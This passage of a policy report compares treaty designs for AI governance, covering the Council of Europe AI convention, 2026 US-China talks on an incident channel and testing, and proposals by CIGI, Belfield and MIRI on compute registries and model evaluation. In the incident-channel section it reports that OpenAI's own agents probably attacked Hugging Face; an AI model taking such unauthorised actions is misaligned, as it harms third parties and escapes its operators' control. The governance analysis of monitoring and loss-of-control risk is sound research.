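| Pandemic Agreement | No; signature must wait for the annex | Unfinished after almost 18 months |

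Whether a dispute over a protocol or annex can delay the main treaty depends on the rule that connects them. If the treaty can enter into force alone, an unfinished protocol cannot legally hold it up, but if signature must wait for an annex, a dispute over the annex delays everything. Negotiators can choose either rule, so other governments can learn little from the label "protocol" or "annex" about how long they may have to wait.

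The cases are much weaker evidence about whether states will eventually resolve a dispute they have postponed. The disputed rules entered into force in three of the four. Even if these treaties were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). The treaties are also well known, which may make success look more common than it is. The Biological Weapons Convention is less encouraging, since it still lacks inspections.

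The cases also don't include a fair comparison with negotiations in which a disputed subject stayed in the main text. Some of those negotiations may have produced a stronger agreement because each side had something to trade, while others may have collapsed and left no treaty to study. The ozone talks might have gone faster or slower if negotiators in Vienna had refused to finish without controls on CFCs.

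The reasons for separating subjects are more useful than the success rate because they suggest different ways to handle the subjects still in dispute. When governments lack knowledge, they can set a date and pay for joint studies, as they did after Vienna. When a state objects on constitutional grounds, the others may have to accept that it will never join the protocol. When the dispute is over benefits, somebody has to pay, and the states that are owed something will be reluctant to let the rest of the treaty start first. Frontier AI testing could raise all three problems at once. Evaluators still disagree about methods, governments may refuse to expose their companies' models to rivals, and countries without frontier developers may ask for a share of the results.

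## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and what have they left out?

The Council of Europe moved racist speech into a protocol to its cybercrime convention, but it handled a disputed subject differently in its AI treaty. States began signing that treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A preparatory committee began work in 2019, and a second committee negotiated the text from 2022. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks of AI systems, and give people ways to challenge decisions that rely on AI. The convention does not require reporting of chips or training runs.

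### Each state decides how to treat its companies

Governments disagreed over whether these duties should extend to private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, led an effort to limit the treaty to public authorities. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies too, as the EU's AI Act does.

Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other measures it considers appropriate. It must announce its choice in a formal declaration and may change it later.

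Unlike a separate protocol, this clause gives every party at least some duty to deal with the risks that companies create. But each government decides how heavy that duty is, which it could not do under a tier. This made it easier for the United States to sign, but it also means that two parties can comply while one regulates its developers strictly and the other does very little. If a frontier safety agreement copied this clause, the United States could offer its voluntary accord with AI companies as an appropriate measure, and other governments would have no right to see test results.

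A party to the convention need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. National defence is entirely outside the convention because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes defence from the organisation's work. European governments had already written similar exemptions into the AI Act. Human-rights groups campaigned against the national security exemption and the weaker duties for companies.

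A baseline agreement could not easily adopt the same exclusions, because military and commercial data centres often use the same chips. If Hostland's defence ministry rented 30,000 of the country's 100,000 H100-equivalents, Hostland would report only 70,000 under an agreement that left out defence. Other governments could not tell whether the other 30,000 were being used to plan troop movements or to train a frontier model.

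The convention also does not apply to research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion matters more for testing because a frontier safety agreement would concentrate on the period when a developer has a new model but has not released it.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, and enters into force about three months after the fifth. By late 2025 its signatories included 16 states and the European Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel had signed, but China had not. No signatory had ratified the convention by the spring of 2025. Five ratifications is a low threshold for a treaty with so many signatories, so the entry rule does not explain the slow start.

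### What Washington and Beijing have put on record

Because China is outside that convention, the United States and China, which have the leading developers, have had to deal with each other directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Most of what the public knows about the American side of their AI talks comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. The table separates the steps that both governments have described from those known mainly from his statements.

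| Date in 2026 | Step | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Start a dialogue between governments | Bessent and China's foreign ministry |
| September | Hold talks on risks and benefits; create a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly identical words |
| 10 November | Exchange practices for testing models before release | Bessent, as something he expected |
| 19 November | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent; China endorsed human control of AI in general |

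At the May summit in Beijing, Bessent announced that the US and China would set up a "protocol", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He meant a set of best practices, rather than a treaty, for keeping criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups away from the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Bessent doubted that the talks would be taking place if China were ahead in AI, and he wanted to write American practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world".

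China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described a wider purpose than Bessent had, saying that the two leading AI powers would promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Experts advised both sides to start small

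After the May announcement, several experts suggested what to leave out. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed keeping "thorny issues" such as American chip exports for separate meetings, which he thought might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. His idea resembles separating compute from safety, but it concerns who may buy chips rather than a duty to report them. A government could accept such a duty while rejecting another government's terms for selling chips.

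In the United States, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended leaving out even more. It proposed that the two governments exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, misuse of AI for weapons, and reliability failures, without negotiating anything that looked like arms control. The talks would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models, and Chinese access to American models. The paper also recommended that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. This plan would produce neither a baseline agreement nor a frontier safety agreement, since nobody would have to report chips or admit an evaluator.

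Chinese specialists made similar suggestions. One, featured in the newsletter aisafetychina, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She preferred technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises simulating an AI crisis, discussions of terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. An article from Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS) put misuse by non-state groups first, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

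Under these proposals, governments could cooperate without sharing a model's weights. An American institute could explain how it tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a Chinese institute could apply the same method to a Chinese model. Neither would have to show the other its model or even the model's answers. This makes the exchange acceptable to governments that fear theft, but each side would learn only how the other says it tests, not whether it ran the tests or what it found.

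### The September agreement

Before Xi visited Washington in September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump predicted that AI would be a big topic but wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same view, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. During the visit, Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control.

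The two governments then announced a channel between them for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, whose next exchange is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council wrote "AI". Yet the White House reported that the presidents had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

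The two governments published separate announcements, but the wording is so similar that there is little doubt both made these promises. Neither presented the promises as a treaty that a legislature would have to approve. The passages on AI do not define an incident or set a time limit for reporting one. In early October, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

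### What an incident channel would need

A government can only warn another about an incident it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff for the job. California and New York have passed such rules as state laws, but the federal government is responsible for the channel.

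Even a strict domestic rule would not help if the company did not know what had happened. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026, but the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials might have spent a week wondering whether the American government was behind the attack, while the American government had nothing to tell them. A channel would still have let them ask, and an honest "we don't know yet" might have calmed things down, but the channel could not have replaced better monitoring inside the company.

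The threshold for a warning would determine how often the governments use the channel. Triolo expects a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese database and left without damaging anything would meet Triolo's condition but not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but leads to many reports about minor events and more chances to reveal something sensitive.

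Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to announce it. It might, however, use the channel to deny responsibility for another party's attack. Sisson adds that news of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

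Confidentiality is a problem here too, because a government may have to reveal what its country's most advanced agents can do, or which weakness they exploited, to explain an accident. Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect such information. Still, a warning after an accident reveals less than a permanent evaluator would, and it does not require either government to list its data centres, which may help explain why the channel was acceptable so early. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

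### Testing practices and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described a further step in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American nonprofit. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

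Exchanging methods could reduce some of the disagreements between evaluators. But Bessent described only an expectation, and neither side would have to adopt the other's practices. American officials would also have to decide how much to disclose, since in August their government had not published the rules for its own reviews.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump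 As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared soon afterwards.

Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry endorsed human control but mentioned no specific limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (in Czech). It is therefore unclear whether the presidents agreed on a rule or Bessent overstated a view they shared.

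His wording left the scope unclear. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions", which could include choosing a target from drone images, and at another of launching a "major military operation", which would cover far less. Centrum.cz asks whether one officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

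A narrower precedent came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make, and probably changes little, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war. But it does show that the two governments are willing to discuss military AI with each other, a subject the Council of Europe had to exclude.

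### Trump's objection to global rules

Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to VOA. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) directly contrasts this with Xi's position. But Trump told a reporter after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He rejected rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails".

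These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies and worldwide rules but accepts deals between Washington and Beijing. That reading also fits the September agreement, which created no organisation and involved no other country. He has not explained what a moderate regulation would contain, so his words are much stronger evidence that there will be more bilateral talks than that the talks will produce any particular duty. He also continued to describe AI as a race in which "whoever wins SI wins".

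Bessent made the same distinction between cooperation and competition. He blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models and argued that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay ahead. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, because keeping a human involved in launching an operation does not affect who has the better model. A limit on frontier training would directly affect that, and outside testing could too if it delayed a release.

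China supports a larger international role in governing AI. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and its foreign ministry regularly says that AI governance is a matter for the whole international community. But Chinese officials have also demanded development, and in their statements from the 2026 summits they did not offer foreign evaluators access to Chinese models. The two governments disagree mainly about who should make the rules, and neither has proposed opening its companies to the other.

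### Compute appeared only as a trade dispute

In practice, incidents came first and testing practices second. Compute came up mainly because the United States was trying to restrict China's supply. Bessent confirmed after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new restrictions on rented chips, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

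Under these conditions, a compute report would immediately have commercial and strategic consequences. A register that named both the hosts and users of chips would help American officials find Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Chinese officials could also use it to learn how much computing power the American controls had denied them. The incident channel avoids these problems because a warning about a runaway agent need not mention who owns the chips.

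Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The agenda already included unfinished tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne and Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chip controls could become part of the same bargain, which would make it harder to treat compute reporting as a technical exchange of figures.

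None of the official announcements quoted here proposes that states report their compute to each other or takes a position on whether such reporting should be separate from model testing. The expert proposals for the dialogue separate safety from export controls, or easy subjects from difficult ones, but they don't cover whether to separate compute reporting from model testing either.

Unofficial meetings have come somewhat closer. American and Chinese participants in a dialogue in October 2025 agreed that AI creates systemic risks no country can address alone. Their consensus text, from the National Committee on US-China Relations (2026), treats trade restrictions separately, as a subject for high-level negotiation. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for domestic registration of models and training runs above certain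 compute or capability thresholds. Such registers would give each government the figures it needs for a baseline agreement. The scientists wanted governments to see the most advanced AI within their own borders, but did not call for them to share that information with one another.

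## Which proposals use separate instruments?

Researchers have worked out in more detail than governments which AI duties belong in which agreement. Three detailed plans date from 2024. Two start with a framework convention, to which states would add protocols on particular subjects. The third links four institutions with different members through access to AI chips. None was designed to separate compute reporting from frontier safety, but they show where the two duties might be placed.

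### A framework convention with some firm duties

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas compare a framework convention with separate treaties for individual problems. A framework convention binds its parties to broad commitments, even while these are vague. A regular meeting of all members, called the conference of the parties, organises later negotiations.

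Villalobos and Maas see such a convention as a way to avoid rival blocs. They thought that if the trends of 2024 continued, the United States and its allies might conclude a model safety treaty with duties light enough to preserve their lead. China might then gather countries that felt excluded into another treaty, with strict rules on risk and strong promises to share AI's benefits. A vaguely worded convention could keep both groups in one system and leave subjects such as model evaluation to a protocol.

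Leaving the details to later protocols also gives governments time to learn. Treaties with many parties are very hard to amend, so a detailed text written in a hurry could keep poor rules in place for decades.

The main weakness of this kind of convention is its vagueness, which is also what attracts states. A government can do only the minimum required, or ratify the general promises and then refuse the protocols that would make them specific. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a convention could create an illusion of regulation and crowd out better solutions.

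Their most serious objection comes from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be slow and difficult too. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. Long delays are common but not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the Vienna Convention.

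They propose a hybrid. The first text would contain specific duties where states already agree, and an existing or new international body would verify compliance immediately. Later protocols would cover more disputed subjects. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste worked this way. Its main text set detailed rules on transport and left liability for later. To reduce the delay, the AI convention could list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. It could also make access to markets or to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance.

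A deadline can make states negotiate without ensuring that they agree, as the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex shows. Economic incentives are a stronger answer to Matz-Lück, although states would first have to agree on the incentives.

The hybrid also depends on finding subjects on which states agree. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to growing support for bans on certain systems. One possible ban would cover highly advanced AI capable of longer-range planning. Expecting states to agree on that ban was optimistic even then. AI companies have since deployed agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a broad version of the ban would now cover commercial products.

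They do not say where compute reporting belongs, but they would base how specific each duty is on political will and technical certainty. A chip registry has fairly high technical certainty but little political will behind it, and mandatory outside testing has little of either. A hybrid convention signed today might therefore include neither duty, only smaller steps such as incident warnings.

The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention faced a similar choice and preferred principles to prescriptive rules. According to GPPi (2026), a Berlin policy institute, they concluded that prescriptive rules could quickly become outdated and put off potential signatories, and they expected the principles to evolve through legal interpretation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that none of the eight jurisdictions that had negotiated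 or signed the convention acquired a duty from it aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

Villalobos and Maas had already criticised that convention for its exemptions and for letting other states join only with the parties' unanimous consent. They want their proposed convention to be open to all states. But if a group made up largely of American allies avoided specific rules to attract signatories, such rules would probably be even harder to agree on in a worldwide convention.

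### The CIGI convention and its nine protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian research organisation CIGI, outlines a possible convention and its protocols. The convention would commit states to "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI and set principles such as proportionality, meaning that joint action should match the scale of the problem. It would also create a conference of the parties and ways to review progress and settle disputes. The paper suggests leaving any other new bodies to the protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly.

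| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits | A: access to safe AI tools and skills; B: AI for global public goods; C: sharing the economic gains |
| Reduce global risks | D: public safety, including weapons and loss of control; E: concentration of power; F: persuasion by AI and freedom of thought; G: military use |
| Decide together | H: legitimate decisions on future AI; I: worldwide reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

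The list is illustrative, and some of these subjects might fit better in separate treaties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with protocol D because a catastrophe could kill millions of people and might become possible within a few years. They also expect states to agree more easily on avoiding disaster than on dividing wealth.

Protocol D would sort AI systems by their risk to global public safety. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules. Anyone developing or using a system with manageable risk would need a licence, which might require outside safety evaluations and protection of the weights against theft. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems with a higher but still tolerable risk, which would keep competing companies from neglecting safety. Nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

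Governments would have to decide how much risk to tolerate. The CIGI paper cites nuclear power plants, where the chance of severe damage to the reactor core must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. If 20 AI systems each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about one in 500. Governments would therefore have to say whether their limit applied to each system or to all of them together.

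No one can yet measure such risks reliably. Where experts disagree, the paper proposes that regulators act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If estimates for a model ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000, regulators would use one in 1,000. This gives developers a reason to pay for better evaluations, but a single pessimistic group could hold up a harmless model if the parties accepted its estimate as reasonable.

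Five bodies would run the system. A **council** would make the political decisions, including where to set the risk thresholds and when to impose sanctions. A scientific **commission** would assess the risk of different kinds of models, using evaluations and rough indicators such as training compute. An **agency** would write the licensing standards, accredit national safety organisations and monitor both states and companies. It would license and audit directly in countries without an accredited organisation. The joint **laboratory** would, with the council's authorisation, train the systems too risky for ordinary developers. An **adjudicator** would hear disputes and recommend penalties to the council.

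None of the nine protocols deals with compute reporting on its own. Protocol D covers compute by requiring cloud companies to have licences and states to let monitors check relevant AI facilities. Hostland would have no duty to report its 100,000 H100-equivalents if it ratified only the convention, and no protocol to join if it wanted to report them without accepting the safety rules. The CIGI plan separates AI safety from benefit-sharing and military use, but keeps compute and frontier safety together.

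A core group could adopt protocol D first, but the protocol should eventually bind every country, because otherwise one state could develop a system that endangers all the others. In the most dangerous scenario, the members would also have to keep non-members from getting the computing power to build such a system. Hostland could still decline to join then, but it might lose access to new chips.

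Matz-Lück's objection applies strongly here because this convention leaves almost all its demanding duties to protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews both framework proposals and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty instead. Cass-Beggs and colleagues answer the concern about delay by letting a core group start and by arguing that the danger gives states enormous incentives to cooperate. They admit that the plan needs "an arguably unprecedented degree of international cooperation" and that they do not yet know how to persuade states to join bodies that would restrict them. Their reply works only if governments come to fear the same dangers. In February 2026, Cass-Beggs still considered the world least prepared for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

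### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge assumes that the best models will keep needing larger training runs, so only a handful of companies will be able to build them. Those companies need new chips every few years, whose supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those producers could therefore sell the chips only to buyers who accept safety rules.

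| Institution | Phases, in order | What participants gain |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Risk assessment before training; stronger security; usage reports and data-centre audits; approval before release | Companies may accumulate the latest chips |
| International AI Agency | First evaluations; a network of national institutes; common standards; compliance checks; trial inspections | Common rules, research and a share of AI's benefits |
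| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip registry; custody records and random audits; security features on chips; refusal of chips to states outside the agency | States may continue to import the latest chips |
| Allied public-private partnership | Agreement on a pilot; the pilot itself; larger investments; absorption of other projects; agreements with adversaries | Shared costs and access to frontier models |

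**Domestic regulation** would at first only require developers to notify their government before training a model above the compute threshold. Later, developers might have to submit a structured argument that the training run was acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they might need approval.

Companies would also report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run, although the auditor would learn only that the chip was in use. After training, government institutes or other outside evaluators would test the model, perhaps with access to its weights. Regulators could then require further safeguards before release.

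National rules would differ, so an **International AI Agency** would harmonise them and check compliance. Like the IAEA, it would promote AI and guard against its dangers. Its work would build on the international AI summits and on cooperation between the AI safety institutes of ten countries and the EU.

The agency would start with cheap checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised. Inspectors might enter the largest data centres only much later, when they could examine a few random racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield contrasts this agency with a proposed organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Checking individual companies and facilities, as his agency would, should reveal more but would expose more of their secrets.

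The **Secure Chips Agreement** comes closest to a baseline agreement. Its registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Participating states could also exchange limited, aggregated figures on data centres and cloud jobs. In the next phase, the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it.

Later chips might contain a processor that needs regular permission to keep working, or might start a frontier training run only after several parties approve it. These features go beyond reporting because they would let other parties stop the computation.

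In the last phase, members would refuse large shipments of advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safety standards. The model is Article III of the NPT, which ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. Hostland would lose much of the freedom that legally separate agreements seem to offer. It could refuse to join the agency, but its data centre would gradually become obsolete because its chip supply would depend on accepting both agreements.

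The **allied partnership** would go further and build frontier models itself. The United States would lead it, with liberal democratic allies and the main Western chip and AI companies as partners. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter jet programme, which shares costs among allies but gives the American government first access. He expects the United States to make the final decisions after consulting the others, who could object or leave. Governments would not ban private frontier training, but chip makers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership.

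Belfield compares this project with one run by private companies and one run by a single government. He ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. He would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage too high. But the partnership might show China redacted risk assessments and test results, or even allow inspections, to prove that it was not preparing a threat.

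The combination creates a conflict of interest, because the states that decided who may import chips would also own the leading AI project. A country that failed its safety review could reasonably suspect that those states wanted to eliminate a competitor.

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that governments do not agree on the danger, that software cannot be inspected like uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that evaluations will supply evidence about the danger, that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres, and that the IAEA is a success by most assessments. His point about data centres is strong for training but does not help once someone has copied the finished weights. His point about evidence is partly circular, since outsiders need access to produce the evidence that would persuade governments to grant it.

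He also expects complaints that the chip agreement would be unfair to states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and would antagonise China. He answers that export controls already exist, and that his scheme would at least offer excluded countries a way to get chips again.

Ansari makes the most damaging technical criticism. He argues that Belfield's proposal and several similar ones depend on mechanisms that are not ready for enforcement, such as secure on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training. Belfield wrote earlier and does not respond to Ansari, but the order of his phases partly addresses the problem. States could begin with the registry and random audits, which come before any special hardware, but they could not yet rely on the chips to detect or stop a hidden training run.

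### Where each plan puts the two duties

| | Villalobos and Maas | CIGI | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | No stated place; first text if states agree | Protocol D, through licences and monitoring | Domestic law and the Secure Chips Agreement |
| Model access and evaluation | Probably a protocol | Protocol D, through licensing | Domestic law, under the agency's standards |
| Who may join | All states; protocols usually only for parties to the convention | All states; a core group could start protocol D | Probably US allies first; the partnership stays closed to adversaries |
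| Who decides | Conference of the parties | Conference of the parties; a council for protocol D | National regulators and member states; Washington in the partnership |
| Who checks | An existing or new international body | The agency and accredited national organisations | National auditors and institutes, then the agency |

Of the three plans, only Belfield's would clearly let states begin a shared chip registry before they agreed on how to test models. This separation would be temporary, since he later uses the chips to enforce the safety standards. None of the plans offers a permanent place to a government that wants to report compute but never accept outside testing.

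*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents its rules in a single draft for illustration, but says that in practice different agreements would probably cover different parts. It adds that inspection details might stay outside the treaty, as they did under the NPT.

### What has changed since 2024

Belfield expected national regulation to grow stricter and become the foundation for his proposed agency. Regulation has become stricter in the EU and two American states. But mandatory US federal reporting has ended, and developers give the government early access to their models only voluntarily, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* explains. The agency would therefore have no federal approval process to harmonise in the United States, the country that matters most. Belfield correctly predicted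 that government institutes would test frontier models in 2025, as the British institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Belfield's assumption about the growth of training runs has held up well so far. He thought the largest run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2022, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Ansari puts the recent pace at about six months. But Belfield warned that major algorithmic improvements would weaken his case. If efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, controlling chips can delay access to the newest capabilities but will not keep older ones scarce.

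Chip access looks less reliable as an incentive than it did in 2024. The United States has kept its export controls, as Belfield predicted, but nothing announced at the 2026 summits made its licensed chip sales to China depend on Chinese safety rules. China is also working to make its own chips, and its companies rent chips abroad, which weakens the threat of an import ban. Chip access could still work as an incentive for a country like Hostland, which has no domestic supplier, but it seems much less likely to work for China.

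Belfield also expected allies to build institutions first and reach agreements with adversaries last. Instead, the United States and China have opened a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel, while no allied agency of the kind he describes exists.

The rival treaties that Villalobos and Maas feared have not appeared either. The two sides are politically divided, but neither has turned its position into a binding treaty on model safety. This weakens the argument that a framework convention is needed to bring competing treaties together. It also leaves more room for a first text than Villalobos and Maas might have expected.

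Cass-Beggs and colleagues correctly expected the United States and China to find some common ground on human control of weapons. They were also right that much of the technology for monitoring compute needed further research, and it still does. Their plan relies on a shared sense of urgency that has not emerged.

Some newer proposals would require less of states. The Strategic Foresight Group wants a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* supports this idea and cites recent UN agreements on cybercrime and ocean conservation as proof that states can still cooperate. Those treaties are encouraging, but neither required the leading powers to let rivals inspect their most valuable companies. The compact should be easier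 to sign because it avoids heavy regulation, but a state could probably accept common definitions without admitting any evaluators.

Other proposals favour a broad legal framework. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the tobacco and climate conventions alongside treaties on aviation and nuclear safety. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework instrument with annexes, covering shared scientific work, a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and fairer access to AI. If the usual rule for annexes applied, a state that joined would accept them all, so Hostland could no longer limit its duties by ratifying only some protocols.

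## Which proposals put tiers inside one treaty?

Two proposals from 2025 would bind every party to all of a treaty's articles, but the heavier duties would begin only when someone carried out a large enough training run, so most parties would have to do little. One would ban frontier development, while the other would let it continue until auditors found an unacceptable risk.

### Registered chips, approved runs and a ban

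*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, by controlling chips, training runs and some research. MIRI's researchers define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they think that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction.

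Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and place it in a declared facility. The party must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the 16-chip threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

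A party must announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips stay under control until somebody certifies their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely.

This goes well beyond the reports in a baseline agreement. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would continuously verify what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity nobody could verify.

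The drafters expect intelligence services to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, so the register would be least reliable near its lower limit. Governments could start with the largest sites and add smaller ones later, but that would give cheats more time to hide chips.

The rules for training depend on the total number of FLOP. The times in the table assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

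| Threshold | Rule above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Time for Hostland's 100,000 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run | 5 years | 7 hours |

By the usual compute formula, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Their owner does not have to declare them, but must report any run on them that will exceed 10²² FLOP. The drafters assume faster computation, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, so the chips would reach that reporting threshold in about a week and the threshold for the full ban in two years. They consider a two-year run impractical enough to leave such small clusters unmonitored.

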